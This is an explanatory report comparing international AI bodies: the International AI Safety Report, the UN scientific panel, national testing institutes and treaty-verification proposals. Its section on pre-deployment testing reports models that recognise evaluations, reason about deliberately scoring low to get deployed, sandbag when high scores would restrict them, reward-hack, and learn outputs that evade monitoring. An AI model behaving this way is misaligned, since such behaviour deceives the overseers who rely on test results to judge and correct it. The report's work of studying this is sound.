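# Scientific assessment, model testing and treaty verification: what the record of existing bodies shows about international AI institutions

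## Three jobs an international AI body could do

International AI institutions are organisations, existing or proposed, through which states work together on artificial intelligence. Proposals for new ones multiplied in 2023. That spring three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for an authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee the most powerful systems. The UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea. Others preferred a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research, or to the UN agency for civil aviation. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, recount this history and add that within a year the search for a single body had faded and many people expected several overlapping ones.

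An international AI body could review the science, test models, or check whether states keep an agreement. So far, governments have built mostly national bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are national institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. Their work makes up most of the practical record available to designers of an international body, and people cite it in arguments for and against bodies that would do quite different work.

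### What each job involves

Scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research, written to inform governments without telling them what to decide. It does not involve inspecting anyone. The IPCC is the usual example. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote the IPCC's then most recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

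Model testing, also called evaluation, is hands-on measurement of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards against misuse work. (In nuclear treaties, "safeguards" means the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.) In 2024, for example, the UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before the company released it.

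Treaty verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether states, including any that may wish to hide a breach, are keeping an international agreement. A United Nations overview divides it into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the information, and judging whether a party has complied. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says its aims are to detect breaches, deter them and build confidence among the parties. No AI treaty of this kind exists, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine the United States and China each checking the other's compliance with a bilateral deal. In the low-technology version, international inspectors visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are.

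Some writers use "verification" more loosely, for confirming any claim about an AI system. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way and distinguishes verification from evaluation, which uncovers information. Verification mostly confirms or refutes a claim that somebody has already made. For example, finding out what data a model was trained on is evaluation, while checking whether a developer trained a given model on a given dataset is verification.

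### Five points of comparison

| | Scientific assessment | Model testing | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | Existing research | A particular model and its protections | A state's conduct, declared and undeclared |
| Whether the examined party cooperates | Nobody is under examination, though companies may withhold data | Usually, since the developer supplies the model | In part at best; the method must survive bad faith |
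| Who controls access | Publishers and holders of data | The developer, unless a law compels it | The inspected state, within what the agreement obliges it to allow |
| What conclusion is drawn | What researchers know, and how firmly | What this model did under these conditions | Whether the state is keeping its obligations |
| Who acts on it | Any government, as it sees fit | The developer, or a regulator | The other parties to the agreement |

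The second row matters most. An assessment needs cooperation mainly to get data. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, relays a warning that climate scientists have rich data, while researchers on digital technologies often face restricted access. Testers also need the model itself, so they depend on a willing developer or on a law that compels an unwilling one.

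Verifiers have to plan for states that try to conceal a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for methods that would work even against determined concealment, and splits the task into four checks. The first is whether the state trained its declared models, and generated their outputs, as it claims. The second is whether those models have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a weapons-related test. The third is whether the declared uses account for all the computing in the state's known data centres. The fourth is whether the state has hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips large enough to break the rules. Only the second check resembles the daily work of a national institute.

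Refusing access also has different consequences in model testing and treaty verification. If a developer turns testers away, they get no result, and they have no further recourse where no law requires the developer to give access. Under a treaty, the other parties can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is in breach, as Baker and colleagues point out from nuclear practice, and the treaty can make the refusal itself a violation.

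The conclusions also differ in political weight. A test result describes what a model can do, and someone still has to decide whether that ability is dangerous enough to act on. A finding of non-compliance is an accusation against a government, which helps explain why the United Nations overview treats verification as a political matter as well as a technical one.

### How proposals divide the work

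Ho and colleagues start from eight functions that an international effort might perform. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most advanced systems), and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper then groups these functions into four model institutions:

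- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, much as the IPCC does for climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, support countries in applying them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and widen access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers, computing power and models together for technical safety research, on the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

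Scientific assessment clearly belongs to the Commission and treaty verification to the Governance Organization, but model testing has no institution of its own. Ho and colleagues assign research into evaluation methods to the Safety Project and list "audits/evaluations" under monitoring compliance. The mildest form of monitoring is states reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger form is an organisation checking whether a country's regulations meet an agreed standard, as in aviation. The strongest is detecting and inspecting large data centres. This grouping treats testing a model that a company has handed over as the same function as searching for a computing site that a government has concealed.

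This is partly because the paper appeared in July 2023, before the UK or the US had an institute. It mentions the British government's planned Foundation Model Taskforce, from which the UK institute later grew, as a possible multilateral effort to do safety research or even build frontier systems. Few people then thought of government testing as a separate line of work.

Maas and Villalobos published their review later the same year and found seven models in the literature: scientific consensus-building; political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation; enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilisation and emergency response; international joint research; and distribution of benefits or access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, still uses this classification. The review has no separate model for testing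 either, but testing appears as an activity within other models. The OpenAI founders' proposed authority, which the review files under enforcement, would "test for compliance with safety standards". One proposed scientific panel, under the first model, would measure and track progress in AI. A joint research body would study AI models to make them more reliable.

The same review cites the IAEA as an example of both regulatory coordination and enforcement, and the agency's nuclear fuel bank as an example of distributing benefits. Somebody who asks for "an IAEA for AI" has therefore not yet said which job the new agency would do. Maas and Villalobos allow for hybrids that combine several functions, and a single organisation could certainly run both a testing laboratory and an inspectorate. It would still need different powers for each, and success in testing models would not give it the powers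 to inspect.

### The inference and its two gaps

Because testing lacks a category of its own, people can easily use its record as evidence about whichever category they are discussing. They reason that because national institutes succeeded (or failed) at some task, an international technical body would too.

Of the related arguments, the most carefully developed is in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which sets out a five-phase path to an International AI Agency. First, the national institutes test the next generation of models. Next, they develop their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to share data and methods. AI summits then turn shared practice into agreed requirements. Monitoring begins with a modest check that companies have published the documents they promised. In the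 last phase, auditors enter data centres to check the chips for tampering.

Belfield argues that each step creates pressure for the next, not that successful testing proves inspections would work. Belfield also argues that test results will supply evidence on how serious the risks are, which could bring governments closer to agreement. Both claims are reasonable, but evidence of danger gives states a motive for a treaty without giving them a way to verify compliance. Belfield seems to recognise that habit alone would not get states to the last phase, since the plan adds a separate incentive by letting only countries with a certified regulatory regime import advanced chips.

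The path is weakest where it moves from one job to another. Belfield compares an agreed set of testing steps to IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety, but IAEA safeguards check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Whether a reactor is safe to run is a separate question, on which the operator and the inspector usually want the same answer. The agency's advisory missions may be a closer match for cooperative testing. Maas and Villalobos report a similar suggestion from a critic of the IAEA analogy, who would look instead to the missions in which the agency acts as an independent third party and assesses how well prepared a country's regulators are.

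Two separate gaps lie between the institutes' record and the conclusions people draw from it.

Successful model testing by one government, or by two close allies, is weak evidence that a body with Chinese and American members would succeed. A national institute answers to one government, which can vet its staff and, if it chooses, legislate over companies on its soil. An international body would employ people from several states, and its members might not want each other to learn what the tests reveal. Ho and colleagues warn that researchers with access to a model through their Safety Project could copy it or work out how to rebuild it, so the project might have to restrict membership and compartmentalize information. Bucknall and colleagues add that elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's full ability, can also help a rival improve its own systems, and that tests of offensive cyber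 skills may expose national secrets. Companies do have a reason to prefer international testing, since they would rather not go through the same tests for a dozen governments.

The other gap is between testing models and verifying a treaty, and it would remain even if a body with worldwide membership tested models very well. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties for countries that want to evaluate each other's models. They must make sure they have the right model, keep the process secure for both sides, and have tests that work. National institutes know a great deal about making tests that work. They face a milder version of the security problem, because they deal with companies rather than hostile states. Their experience helps least with confirming that they have the right model, since a state hiding a breach has a much stronger reason than a cooperative developer to substitute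 a less dangerous one. Scher and Thiergart suggest sealed computing environments that run only code both sides have approved and that confirm the tested model is the one in use, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Such evaluations would also cover only models that a state has admitted to having.

A project can cross one gap without crossing the other. When institutes from several countries test a model together, they cross the first gap but are still doing the same job. A national regulator that audited domestic data centres for unreported training runs would begin to cross the second without any international involvement, although its opponents would be companies rather than foreign intelligence services.

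Failure at one job, like success, does not reliably carry over to another. If the institutes found that their tests could not measure some dangerous ability with any confidence, that would badly damage a treaty requiring every model to score below a set level on such a test. It would not affect inspectors checking a treaty that limited the number of operations a state may use to train a model, because they would be counting computation.

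Bucknall and colleagues judge that geopolitical rivals would find research on verification methods less difficult to share than work on evaluations, partly because confirming known claims reveals less than uncovering new abilities. A stalled joint testing programme would therefore be weak evidence about the prospects for joint work on verification. Letting a rival use verification methods on you, however, is a much larger step than developing them together.

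The institutes' record can still help people who design treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons did not depend on close similarity between the two. The comparisons gave researchers concepts and warnings, and widened the range of options they were prepared to discuss. The institutes' record can do the same for verification. Predicting whether a new body will succeed requires closer similarity, because differences between the cases directly weaken the prediction.

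### An example: early access to a model

Suppose a developer gives a national institute access to a model a few weeks before release. The institute tests the model and reports a weakness, and the developer fixes it.

This is good evidence about testing because it shows that government staff can prepare and complete useful tests in the time available, that the security arrangements satisfied the company, and that somebody acted on the result. The evidence will be stronger if the same thing happens with several developers and models.

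A developer's decision to let an institute test its model is very weak evidence of whether a rival state would admit inspectors. The developer volunteered, chose which model to share and could withdraw access. It may have wanted the institute's expertise, or goodwill with its own government. A rival state would be letting in people who might report to its adversary. Ho and colleagues expect some states to hold back from high-stakes agreements because they fear that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will carry off state secrets. The developer faced neither problem in that form. The institute also did not have to search for undisclosed models, which is where much of a verifier's work would begin.

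If the developer had turned the institute away, that would have been equally uninformative, because its government might still sign a treaty and then compel the company to comply.

Cases in which rivals let each other look are better evidence than early access to a model, which involves no bargaining over what an adversary may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states accepted unarmed observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own. Those terms show what wary governments asked for before they let an adversary observe them.

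The rows of the table can therefore serve as questions for any assessment body, testing institute or inspectorate whose record someone offers as a precedent:

1. What did it examine: research, a model, or the conduct of a state?
2. Did the examined party cooperate, and could the work have survived if it had not?
3. Who controlled access, and could they withdraw it?
4. What conclusion did the body draw?
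5. Who acted on that conclusion, and what could they do if the examined party objected?

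## The International AI Safety Report: an assessment written by independent experts

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks.

The project began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page that accompanied the first full edition, 30 nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver the report, which it initially called the State of Science report. An interim version came out in May 2024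 for a summit in Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 for one in Paris, and the second in February 2026 for one in India.

A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) covered evidence published before December 2025 and found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By the end of 2026, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The team had tried to reduce this problem by publishing shorter Key Updates between editions, in October and November 2025. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025) gave the pace of the field as the reason.

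### How the writers produce it

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for the first report. The government said it took inspiration from bodies such as the IPCC.

Under these rules, the chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording. The chair also appoints senior advisers to guide the writers. A secretariat handles the administration. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and must meet at least twice per report.

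For the 2026 edition, the chair, two lead writers and the leads for individual chapters headed a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered all the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate. In all, over 100 experts took part.

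Governments chose different kinds of people for the panel. In July 2025 Canada's nominee was its chief science adviser, China's was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony Group. Some of them work for the state that nominated them and others do not, so a panel member's comment does not always come from a government.

When panel members disagree, the chair and secretariat look for consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee therefore cannot delete a sentence. The UK government wrote these procedures for the first report and intended to review them before later reports. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for 2026, in which the writing team, led by the chair, had full discretion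 over the content.

The UK government, which commissioned the report and picked its chair, states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the 2025 edition. The rules support this claim as far as formal power goes, but they cannot rule out subtler influence. Writers who want governments to keep nominating experts have some reason to phrase things carefully.

### The United States leaves the list

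Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the United Nations, but none from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The United States had taken part until shortly before. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of July 2025 named a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce, and in November Bengio (2025) still counted 30 countries in *Second Key Update*.

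Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for an explanation. The United States may have objected to something in the text, or it may equally have been avoiding international commitments in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

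The departure did little practical damage to the report. Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and other American universities still helped to write it, and the large American AI companies still reviewed it. Most of the evidence was in published papers, which the writers could read regardless of the US government's position. The report probably lost some authority in Washington, where officials can now more easily dismiss it as somebody else's work.

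### Emerging risks and the evidence dilemma

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Emerging risks include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Bengio writes in the foreword that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. This also leaves broader questions to other efforts, including the UN's scientific panel on AI.

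This choice means the report focuses on the area where evidence is weakest. Researchers have solid data on some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future abilities they rely on modelling, laboratory experiments and theoretical argument.

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. The evidence is slow to arrive partly because nobody can yet reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and partly because developers do not publish everything they know about their training data and internal tests.

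Several developers faced the dilemma in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards against misuse. If the models were no help to novices, the safeguards brought cost and inconvenience for little benefit. But if the companies had waited for proof of danger, an attack might have provided it.

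Evidence about jobs raises the same problem over a longer period. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI use and overall employment, while others found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A labour ministry could read this as an early warning or as a temporary adjustment, and it may not learn which is right until helping those workers has become more expensive.

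The dilemma also helps to explain why the report recommends no policies. The 2024 principles require neutrality on policy issues. Research can help to estimate how likely a harm is and how well a safeguard works, but how much risk to accept in return for the benefits is a political choice. Bengio and colleagues expect acceptable levels of risk to vary between regions. Leaving out recommendations also makes the report easier to agree on, because nominees from China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia are much more likely to agree on what a study found than on what the law should be.

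In practice, evidence is hard to separate from advice. The executive summary states in a heading that layering several approaches "offers more robust risk management". Many readers will take that as a recommendation, though the report presents it as a finding.

### Following one finding back to its tests

According to Bengio and colleagues, one of the main developments since the first edition is that reliable pre-deployment testing (testing a model before its developer releases it) has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Either behavior could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed until after the model's release.

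In its section on loss of control, the International AI Safety Report cites five sources for the claim that leading models are starting to recognise tests reliably. Two are its references for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which cover the developers' own tests. The other three include a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, from which the report reproduces samples of the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model in two evaluations.

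In one of these evaluations, o3 answered questions from a test of dangerous abilities after being told that a high score might have consequences, such as developers removing the ability. Its reasoning included the possibility that the task was an alignment test, and the question of whether to do badly on purpose in order to get deployed. In the other, the testers set unrealistic tasks to see whether the model would falsely mark them as complete. The model's reasoning included statements that the tasks made no sense and that this might be a test.

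The second reason is "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing what the testers intended. This can make the model look better at a task than it is. In other experiments, some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would restrict their deployment. Testers are designing evaluations to catch such behaviour, but early efforts have only reduced it. Penalising it can also teach a model to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

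Testing was already difficult, because good test results often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a user's false beliefs, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

This is good evidence that models sometimes recognise tests, and that the results can mislead when they do. It is weaker evidence about how much less reliable testing has become overall, because test results don't show how many dangerous abilities testers missed. The International AI Safety Report is suitably careful, saying that dangerous abilities "could" go undetected and warning that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use.

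The writers ran none of these tests themselves. They could compare the results and point out gaps, but they could not order another run or examine a model that nobody had written about. If the developers had kept their results private, the finding would have rested on fewer studies. An assessment body therefore does not replace testers, and its conclusions about the newest models can only be as good as what testers and developers choose to publish.

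### A testing institute as host

The UK AI Security Institute houses the report's secretariat. The 2026 edition names 14 secretariat staff, of whom nine work at the institute and five at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal with which Bengio is affiliated. This arrangement does not by itself show that a testing body can produce an international assessment.

The secretariat's duties under the 2024 procedures do not support that conclusion. The secretariat recruits the writers on the chair's behalf, works with governments to form the panel, convenes the panel's meetings, collates its comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It also advises the chair on who should write and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. A secretariat can influence a document this way without having a vote on it, but the work is organising and editing. None of the writers named in the 2026 edition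 lists the institute as an affiliation.

The institute separately contributes evidence to the report. One chart uses the institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on skills that a model would need to copy itself to new computers and keep running. The models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on the rest were less consistent. People outside the institute decided how much weight the results deserved, so its staff did not have to judge their own work.

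The institute has shown that it can host an assessment, which requires staff, money and the trust of the participating countries. China kept a nominee on the panel although the secretariat sat inside the British government. This suggests that a national host does not necessarily drive away a rival country, at least when the work uses mainly published research. The UK agreed to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries settled on a long-term international home, but it was still doing so in February 2026.

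### Evidence that governments used the report

Governments have received the report. Summit hosts put it on their programmes, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Panel members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, summarises the second edition and names Australia's panel member. This publicity is little evidence of whether the report changed any official's decisions.

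There is better evidence that the report has influenced research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out what a broad group of researchers think the field should study, draws its proposals partly from the report. Government representatives, academics and AI developers took part in the exercise. But Bengio sat on its steering committee, so the exercise already had a direct link to the report.

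In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. Canada, France, Japan and the UK were among the signatories. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and recognised that the international network of testing institutes could help make methods and results more comparable. The declaration does not mention the report, although it addresses many of the same concerns, including misuse, loss of control and the need for better evaluations. Its drafters may well have read the report without citing it. The network, however, offered them shared testing methods they could use.

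The ban on recommendations makes the report's influence harder to trace. If the report proposed laws, one could count how many governments passed them. Without such proposals, the most convincing evidence would be an official record that a finding had changed a decision, and none of these documents is such a record.

### Implications for testing and verification

Governments could accept an academic's final say over this report because its findings do not oblige any state to admit inspectors, hand over a model or change a law. If a treaty body found a state in breach, the other parties might impose penalties or abandon the agreement. Few governments would leave that judgement to a chair whom another government had appointed. The report's procedure is therefore worth copying for another assessment but would work poorly for an inspectorate.

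The American departure would also have hurt a testing body or an inspectorate far more. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 and China 24.2%. Without the cooperation of American companies, a testing body would be largely limited to models they had already released. An inspectorate without access to American data centres could not verify a limit on frontier training, because much of that training would happen there.

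The report is more useful to treaty designers for its findings. Its evidence that models can recognise tests counts against treaties that rely on test scores, but not against limits on the computing power used in training. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now also improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power when it answers, so a limit on training alone may miss some of the systems it was meant to cover.

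## The UN scientific panel on AI: an assessment mandated by governments

A single government picked the chair of the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations has since created a second scientific assessment through its General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which reviews research, and the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss AI policy.

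### The mandate

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's membership at 40 people, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They are to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must write one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and they may add thematic briefs. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, discuss the panel's work with the Assembly up to twice a year.

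The panel's work is scientific assessment. It may form working groups and consult outside experts, but it has no right to test a model, see a company's records or question a government. The Assembly also limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, which probably made consensus easier, since few governments want an international panel to discuss their weapons programmes.

Governments chose who would sit on the panel, but they have no formal say over what it writes. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. The list must balance expertise, disciplines, regions and gender, with "due consideration" for candidates whom states nominate. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution contains no procedure for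 governments to approve the report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the UN does not review or approve the findings either.

Governments still have some influence over the panel through its funding and mandate. The secretariat has to manage within existing UN resources, so the panel relies partly on voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the first report. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the panel. A government cannot use funding or the review to delete a sentence from a report, but scientists whose budget and mandate will soon be discussed have some reason not to offend many governments at once.

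The panel presents its report for political discussion at the Global Dialogue, which lasts up to two days a year. The Dialogue's co-chairs, who are diplomats, then write a summary of the discussion. After the second session, in New York in 2027, they are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The panel's findings could therefore enter an agreed political text, but no government has to respond to them at any stage.

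### The vote on the members

The open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. When the Secretary-General's list reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a large state-owned bank. The vote covered the whole list, so Ukraine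 could not vote against that nominee alone.

The United States voted against the panel, but two Americans are members, as are two Chinese experts. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel has the help of American scientists without the backing of their government.

Britain voted in favour and made the most practical request, which was that the members agree among themselves how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and publish those procedures. The panel's first report, in July 2026, met only part of this request. It says that the text represents a broad consensus, that no member has to endorse every point, and that members have promised not to take instructions from any government. Editors on the secretariat are UN University staff but answer to the panel on content. The report gives no rule for settling a dispute over the evidence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues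 (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise it for leaving open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The criticism is fair, though not very damaging to a body that was four months old. The panel could answer most of it by publishing the procedures Britain asked for.

### Who holds the evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026, when its members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel had about three months to write its *Preliminary Report*.

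The panel's first finding is that AI is advancing faster than people can measure or govern it. Part of the reason is that companies hold most of the evidence and design most of the safety tests of their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess to common standards, and concludes that assurance about the safety of AI largely depends on developers' goodwill.

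The panel cites the second International AI Safety Report for this passage. The two documents agree, but this is not independent confirmation, because one relies on the other and Bengio chaired both. The claim also generalises about governments. A few have national institutes that test models directly, while the panel finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced systems.

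Other measurement problems would remain even if companies shared everything:

- Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training, so a high score may not carry over to similar questions.
- Many tests have become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, which leaves little room to tell a very able model from a better one.
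- Models can recognise tests, as the International AI Safety Report also found.
- AI agents use tools and work for long periods without supervision, and testers lack good methods for judging how they behave, especially when several agents interact.

Because of the last problem, the panel argues that testers should evaluate the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. This is sensible, but it makes results go out of date faster, because a company can change an agent's tools in an afternoon.

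The panel describes three responses, each of which requires money or access that the panel cannot supply. First, testers can build realistic environments in which a model has to carry out a task, though these cost far more than question-and-answer tests. Second, they can examine a model's internal activity, for example by training another program to predict from it whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than usual. Third, testers can monitor a system after its release through usage data and incident reports, but this works poorly for models that anyone can download and run privately.

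The panel's broad membership may have helped it to notice that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, a problem that a small group of rich countries could easily overlook. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". An institute that tests a model only in English could therefore pass one that is dangerous in other languages. Raising this problem is the kind of contribution that people hope for from a wide membership, though nobody can show that it is in the report because an Ethiopian and other African researchers sit on the panel.

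The panel uses "AI verification" to mean assessing whether a system works as intended, which is model testing. Its conclusion that verification remains an open challenge is therefore not evidence about whether inspectors could check compliance with a treaty. In the press release for the report (United Nations, 2026), the official who coordinates the secretariat described the realities the report sets out as "independently verified". The panel had reviewed existing research without testing any model or auditing any company.

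### What the panel could not conclude

The panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It does not know whether AI's gains on particular tasks will add up to growth across the economy, or how AI will affect jobs. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but it remains unclear how great the danger from non-state groups is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Evidence is patchy on AI's environmental costs, its supply chain, and how millions of private conversations with chatbots affect a society as a whole.

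The remaining gap is in evidence of whether AI governance works. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes of ethics, and found that their effects are rarely measured. For some, only inputs are measured, such as money spent or staff trained. People who cite the success of a national or corporate scheme as a reason to create an international body will therefore usually have little proof of that success. The panel is considering a separate brief on this question.

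According to the report, the panel may not study autonomous weapons or the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. Military and civilian subjects are difficult to separate, however. Two pages of the same report cover models that find flaws in widely used software, an ability that would interest armies as much as criminals. A treaty between rival powers would probably deal with such abilities, but the panel could assess only their civilian uses.

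### How the IPCC works

People most often cite the IPCC, the body that reviews climate research, as the model for the panel. Governments founded it in 1988 through two UN agencies. Like the panel, it does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second.

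In the last step, which is unusual, government delegates meet for days to go through each major report's Summary for Policymakers and must agree on every line by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that conflicts with the underlying chapters. Governments also accept the full report, but without debating it line by line.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | A bureau that governments elect | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
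| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The panel's members |
| How often a full assessment appears | Every six to seven years | Every year |
| Review from outside | Several rounds, by experts and governments | Wider consultation to follow the preliminary report |
| What governments have agreed to | Every line of the summary | The mandate and the membership |

Line-by-line approval makes a summary hard for governments to disown. If a delegate disputes the science in a climate negotiation, others can point to a sentence that the delegate's own government accepted. But approval also lets governments remove sound findings. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed from a summary some figures that broke down emissions by countries' income level. The scientists had made no mistake, but some governments feared that the figures would weaken their position in the next round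 of talks. The material stayed in the underlying report, which far fewer officials read.

States disagreed about how closely the AI panel should follow this model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the resolution's compromise, states can nominate candidates and vote on the list, but they do not negotiate the findings.

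### Rigour, legitimacy and speed

An assessment is rigorous if its conclusions follow from the evidence, and legitimate if governments accept it as a fair basis for discussion. Giving governments more say over the text commits them to it more firmly, but also gives them more chances to weaken it.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed two separate assessments, concluding that no single process could do both well. The UN would produce broad reports with deep involvement from member states, over a cycle of several years, much as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a yearly assessment of the risks of advanced AI, building on what became the International AI Safety Report. The UN could host both, but the paper warned that the second might then lose its speed, focus and independence. It recommended that the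 two coordinate while keeping their separate strengths.

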